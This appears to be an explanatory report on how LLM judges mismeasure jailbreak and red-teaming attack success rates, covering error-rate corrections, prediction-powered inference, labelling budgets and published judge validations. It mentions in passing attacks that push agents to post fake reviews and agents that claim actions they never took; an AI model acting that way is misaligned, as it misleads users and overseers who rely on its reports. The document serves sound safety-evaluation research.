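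Clear instructions seem to help labellers agree. Timm and colleagues' labellers first labelled ten shared examples, discussed their differences and refined the rules. They then reached a kappa of 0.80 on the one-fifth of the sample that two people labelled. The annotators in *Break Me If You Can* reached 0.87. But labellers who agree can still be wrong. Timm and colleagues' labellers were not specialists in biology or chemistry, and they checked whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was accurate.

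### When can two success rates be compared?

An inaccurate ASR may still rank two targets correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues use measurement theory from the social sciences to ask when such comparisons are valid. Their formula for the expected ASR implies that if the judge has the same recall and false positive rate on both targets, the gap between the reported rates is the real gap multiplied by J, the recall minus the false positive rate. J is about 0.81 with the HarmBench classifier's figures from Gao's test, so a real gap of ten percentage points would shrink to about eight, and the safer target would still look safer.

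A judge can rank two targets in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose one target gives harmful answers 20% of the time and another 15%, and the judge catches 95% of them in both cases. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the first target's harmless answers and 15% of the second's, the reported attack success rate is 23% for the first and 27% for the second.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges' errors stay the same across targets. Timm and colleagues' judge missed 24.7% of the successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of those on Grok 4.3, so its misses would hardly affect a comparison between the two. Erez and colleagues found that disagreement between judges depended mainly on the kind of attack and was similar for all three targets. This would make it safer to compare two targets under one attack than two attacks on one target, although even with equal rates of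 disagreement, judges could overcount successes on one target and undercount them on another.

Schwinn and colleagues found that the difficulty of an attack type depended on the target. Direct requests were among the hardest cases for one target and considerably easier for another. Their sample of flagged answers probably magnifies such differences. Beyer and colleagues add that small datasets and inconsistent methods also introduce noise, which can make a fair comparison impossible even before judging begins. A human check that covers only one target, or pools all of them, cannot rule out a reversal. Reviewers need to label answers from each target and each attack in the comparison, including some that the judge did not flag.

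## How can judge errors be corrected or reduced?

Schwinn and colleagues corrected attack success rates (ASR) by multiplying them by the judge's precision, and Gao recommends the same. This removes false positives but leaves out the harm the judge missed. In the first section's invented data, it would lower the reported ASR from 25% to 15%, although the real rate was 20%.

As a share of all answers, the true positives equal both the reported rate times precision and the real rate times recall. Therefore

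real rate = reported rate × precision / recall

which gives 0.25 × 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.20, as it should.

Correcting a judge's reported harm rate for precision alone works well for some judges and poorly for others because, as Gao acknowledges, it does not address low recall. In Gao's test, 45% of the answers were harmful. The HarmBench classifier reported 53%, and multiplying by its precision brings that to 44%. Qwen2.5-7B reported 8.4%, and the same correction lowers it to 7.9%, slightly further from the truth.

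A second correction uses the judge's error rates. If a is the false positive rate and b the false negative rate (1 minus recall), the first section's formula for the expected ASR becomes

reported rate = real rate × (1 − b) + (1 − real rate) × a

and rearranging gives

real rate = (reported rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. In the invented data, a is 0.125 and b is 0.25, so the estimate is (0.25 − 0.125) / 0.625, which is again 0.20.

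The two formulas always agree on the answers used to measure the judge. They can disagree badly on new ones.

### The same judge can overcount and undercount

Subtracting the real rate from the reported rate gives the judge's bias:

bias = a − (a + b) × real rate

A judge with fixed error rates overcounts successful attacks when attacks rarely work and undercounts them when attacks usually work. The bias is zero when the true success rate is a / (a + b), where a is the judge's false positive rate and b is its false negative rate.

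*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail about its judge, gpt-oss-20b, to work this through. Two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 300 conversations from eight pairings of attacker and target, and 279 of those conversations were usable.

| | Judge: violation | Judge: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| People: violation | 104 | 18 |
| People: no violation | 15 | 142 |

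These counts give a = 15/157, or 9.6%, and b = 18/122, or 14.8%. Rahman and colleagues raised them to 12% and 15% to allow for sampling error. The next table shows what a judge with these higher error rates would report.

| Real rate | Reported rate | Bias (points) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | +9 | 44% |
| 44% | 44% | 0 | 85% |
| 90% | 78% | −12 | 98% |

The paper estimates that its success rates are accurate to within about 2.5 points. Given the judge's error rates, this is true only when the real success rate is between about 35% and 54%. The labelled sample happened to fall in this range. People found violations in 44% of the conversations and the judge found them in 43%, so the judge looked almost unbiased.

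The attack's average reported rate was 70.6%, well outside the range. Rahman and colleagues used the right formula to correct it but made an arithmetic mistake. They give the corrected rate as about 0.70, but (0.706 − 0.12) / 0.73 is 0.80. On these figures, the judge's errors lowered the reported success rate by about ten points.

Even the 80% is doubtful, because the validation treated any violation as positive, while the success rate counts only severe ones. The two annotators also never resolved their disagreements about severity. In addition, an attack counts as successful if any answer in up to three eight-turn conversations gets a "severe" verdict, which gives the judge many chances to produce a false positive.

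Another figure in the paper shows that the correction formula does not fit this kind of test. An older attack had a reported success rate of 89.6% against targets without a protective prompt, and the formula raises that to 106%. A judge that misses 15% of harmful answers can flag more than 85% of requests only if it judges each request more than once.

### Why precision does not carry over

Precision depends on the share of answers that are harmful, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose testers measure a precision of 98% and a recall of 85% on an attack that usually works, then use those figures to correct a weak attack's reported rate of 19%. They would get a corrected rate of 22%, but the real rate is 10%.

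Rahman and colleagues' labels show the same problem on real data. Correcting the 70.6% gives 72% with the sample's precision and recall, but 81% with the sample's unrounded error rates. The first calculation assumes precision stayed at 87% even though the judge flagged a much larger share of the answers.

Error rates are safer to reuse because they don't depend directly on the real rate. But they carry over only if the judge's accuracy on each type of answer, harmful and harmless, is the same in both tests, and often it isn't. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined what happens when this condition fails, using exam questions instead of harmful requests. The judge marked answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B, as right or wrong. On the biology questions, Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The table shows each method's estimate of that lead with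 Mistral Large as judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing one set of error rates made the comparison much less accurate than leaving it uncorrected, yet the interval was narrow. Much of the error comes from the small denominator, 1 − *a* − *b*. This is the same J as before, recall minus the false positive rate, and it was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any mistake in the error rates about elevenfold. With J at 0.73, as for Rahman and colleagues' judge, a two-point mistake in *a* changes the result by at most about three points.

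A shared correction can mislead even when J is reasonable. On the mathematics questions, J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models performed almost equally well. Fiedler recommends publishing each model's J and the difference between the two values, with intervals, and making weaker claims when either J or the difference looks bad.

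### How many labels does a correction need?

Suppose people label 200 flagged answers and find that 80% are harmful. The 95% margin of error on that precision is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.055

or 5.5 points either way. With 100 labels it is about 8 points, and halving the 5.5 would take 800. If the judge had flagged half of all answers, its precision-corrected rate would be 40%, give or take about 3 points.

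Missed harm takes more work to measure because few of the answers a judge passes are harmful. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and 80 of those are harmful. People read 200 of the other 900 and find four harmful ones. That suggests 18 misses in all, but the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 45. The judge's recall could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 94%, and the true rate of harmful answers from 8.5% to 12.5%.

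Testers often label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, which is fine for measuring precision but distorts recall. In the invented data, the judge flagged 50 answers, 30 of them harmful, and passed 150, 10 of them harmful. Labelling all 50 flagged answers and a random 50 of the unflagged ones would find 30 true positives and about 3 misses, for an apparent recall of 90% instead of the real 75%. Counting each labelled unflagged answer three times corrects this.

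Lee and colleagues also give the uncertainty of a rate corrected with error rates. If testers can run the judge on as many answers as they like, the variance is approximately

[(1 − θ)² · a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² · b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

where θ is the corrected rate and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers with human labels. For Rahman and colleagues' 81%, it gives a margin of about 7 points either way, even with 279 labels and before allowing for the limited number of requests.

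Labels on harmless answers matter most when attacks rarely succeed, because of the (1 − θ)² term. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers and flags 10% of all answers, Lee and colleagues' rule is to label about nine harmless answers for every harmful one. Too few labels of one kind can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, estimated one error rate from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

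#### When people alone do better

Testers with a fixed number of human labels could skip the judge and estimate the success rate directly from the labels. Lee and colleagues work out when this is more precise than using the judge and correcting for its error rates. If a judge is right on 90% of harmful answers and 90% of harmless ones, the corrected estimate is more precise only when the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. If the judge is below about 85% on both, the corrected estimate is never more precise. For a well-defended target that fails 5% of the time, labelling a random sample by hand gives an estimate with about a third of the variance of the corrected estimate from the 90% judge.

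Prediction-powered inference combines human labels with the judge's. Testers label a random sample from the test, find the judge's average error on it, and subtract that from the judge's reported rate. In the invented data, the judge flagged 25% and people flagged 20%, so the average error is 5 points. If the judge then flagged 27% of a much larger set from the same test, the estimate would be 22%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight the worse it is, and uses only the human labels if the judge is bad enough. Fiedler cites *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which found PPI++ more precise than the error-rate correction. In the biology example, PPI++ was the only method that clearly put the right model ahead, though it overstated the lead.

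Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same test. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, its basic version became biased as soon as the labelled answers had a different real rate from the test answers, while the error-rate correction did not. Prediction-powered inference is therefore better for testers who can label each attack and target afresh. Testers who have only someone else's labels must use the error-rate correction, which assumes that the judge behaves the same way on their own answers.

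### Labelling each attack and each target

Beyer and colleagues tested that hope in March 2025 by running the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's small judge on nearly 5.3 million answers. The gap between the two judges' attack success rates reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some targets. It varied widely even among four targets derived from the same Mistral 7B model.

They ask anyone who proposes a new attack or defence to check about 100 answers by hand, report results from several widely used judges, and allow for false positives when an attack makes many attempts. With 100 labels, a researcher could detect a drop in a judge's precision from 80% to 50%, but could not distinguish 80% from 85%. The labelling work also grows quickly. At 100 labels per pairing, comparing five attacks on four targets would take 2,000 labels.

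Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing view that research can progress with flawed measures. Image generation, for example, improved rapidly while researchers used scores that disagreed with human perception. This is somewhat reassuring for people developing attacks, who need to know only roughly which ideas work, but it doesn't help a company decide whether a 3% attack success rate is low enough to release a model.

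### Better instructions

Rewriting the grading instructions is the easiest way to reduce errors. The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov et al., 2026) compared five ways of instructing a judge on four sets of expert-graded answers, including HarmBench. A single clear rubric worked best, reducing the average gap between the judge's score and the expert's by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale, relative to the baseline judges. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. Optimising the prompt with software often added noise or fitted the judge too closely to the synthetic examples used for tuning.

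Breaking up the answer may help more than breaking up the rubric. In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 90% of attacks on GPT-5 successful, while people judged only 65% successful. The attack draws long, scholarly answers in which any harmful content is hard to find. When a model first extracted the core harmful claims and the judge graded only those, the judge's figure fell to 70%. The comparison covered 20 answers, so the remaining gap is one answer.

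Changing a judge's instructions changes its error rates, so testers must measure those rates again. They don't need new human labels, because the new judge can grade the answers that people have already labelled. But they should tune the instructions on only some of those labels and measure the errors on the rest, or the judge will seem more accurate than it is.

### Checking what an agent did

An agent that can send email or edit files may do harm that its final message doesn't mention, or claim to have done something it never did. Suppose an attacker tries to get an agent to post a fake restaurant review. A judge has to decide from the transcript whether the agent posted it, but a program can look for the review on a test copy of the site.

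*SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on computer-using agents, kept a language model as the judge but had it decide from evidence of what the agent executed. People then checked 100 runs, chosen at random within each system and defence setting. They saw the task, the log, the final response and the files the agent had produced, but not the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96 runs, and the other four were false positives.

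This is a good result, but the sample is small. The published kappa of 0.911 is consistent with either 32 or 64 real successes, so even with no misses in the sample, the true miss rate could be several percent. The paper reports a statistical test that found no systematic bias (p = 0.125). With only four disagreements, the test could not have detected any, because its lowest possible p-value is 0.125, which occurs when all four point the same way. The audit also did not include a judge that saw only the transcript, so it did not measure how much the execution evidence helped.

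Checks on an agent's effects can also miss harmful behavior. A program that looks for the review on one site will miss it on another, and an agent that tried to post the review but failed because of a technical fault will pass as safe. These checks also help little when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for a crime.

### Sending borderline cases to people

If a judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, people can review the answers that score near the cutoff and correct the judge's errors. Suppose a judge makes 60 errors on 1,000 answers, 40 of them among the 100 closest to the cutoff. Reviewing those 100 would correct two thirds of the errors with a tenth of the work of reviewing every answer. It would miss the other 20, where the judge was confidently wrong and the scores were further from the cutoff.

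Testers therefore need a second, random sample from the remaining 900 to estimate the errors left there. They shouldn't calculate the judge's error rates from the borderline labels alone, because these answers are the hardest and would greatly overstate those rates. Testers can also use disagreement within a panel of judges to choose cases for review, but this misses errors that all the judges share.

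### What developers and public bodies do now

Public guidance on automated grading mostly covers tests of what models can do. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias, but it explicitly excludes red teaming. NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a network of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its document builds on AI 800-2, a US draft that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened for comment until March 31, 2026.

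*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian regression to assess the judge and answer the main research question in a single analysis, so uncertainty about the judge carries through to the final result. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* demonstrates a similar framework on simulated examples. Such examples can show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in red teaming.

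Some developers of red-teaming tests publish their judges' error rates. MLCommons, an industry consortium, gives a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7% and a "false safe" rate of 17.1% for the judge in version 0.5 of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. The table treats the first rate as a share of harmless answers and the second as a share of harmful answers, and also includes three other validations. The last two columns show what each judge would report if its error rates stayed the same and it gave one verdict per answer.

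| Validation | False positive rate | False negative rate | Reported if 10% are harmful | Reported if 80% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | 29.7% | 17.1% | 35% | 72% |
| *SARSteer* | 13.7% | 1.6% | 22% | 81% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 9.6% | 14.8% | 17% | 70% |
| Timm and colleagues | 2.3% | 23.6% | 10% | 62% |

A target that gives harmful answers 10% of the time could score anywhere from 10% to 35%, depending on who tests it. Timm and colleagues' judge gets the 10% right only because its two kinds of error happen to cancel at that rate. It would report 62% for a target that fails 80% of the time.
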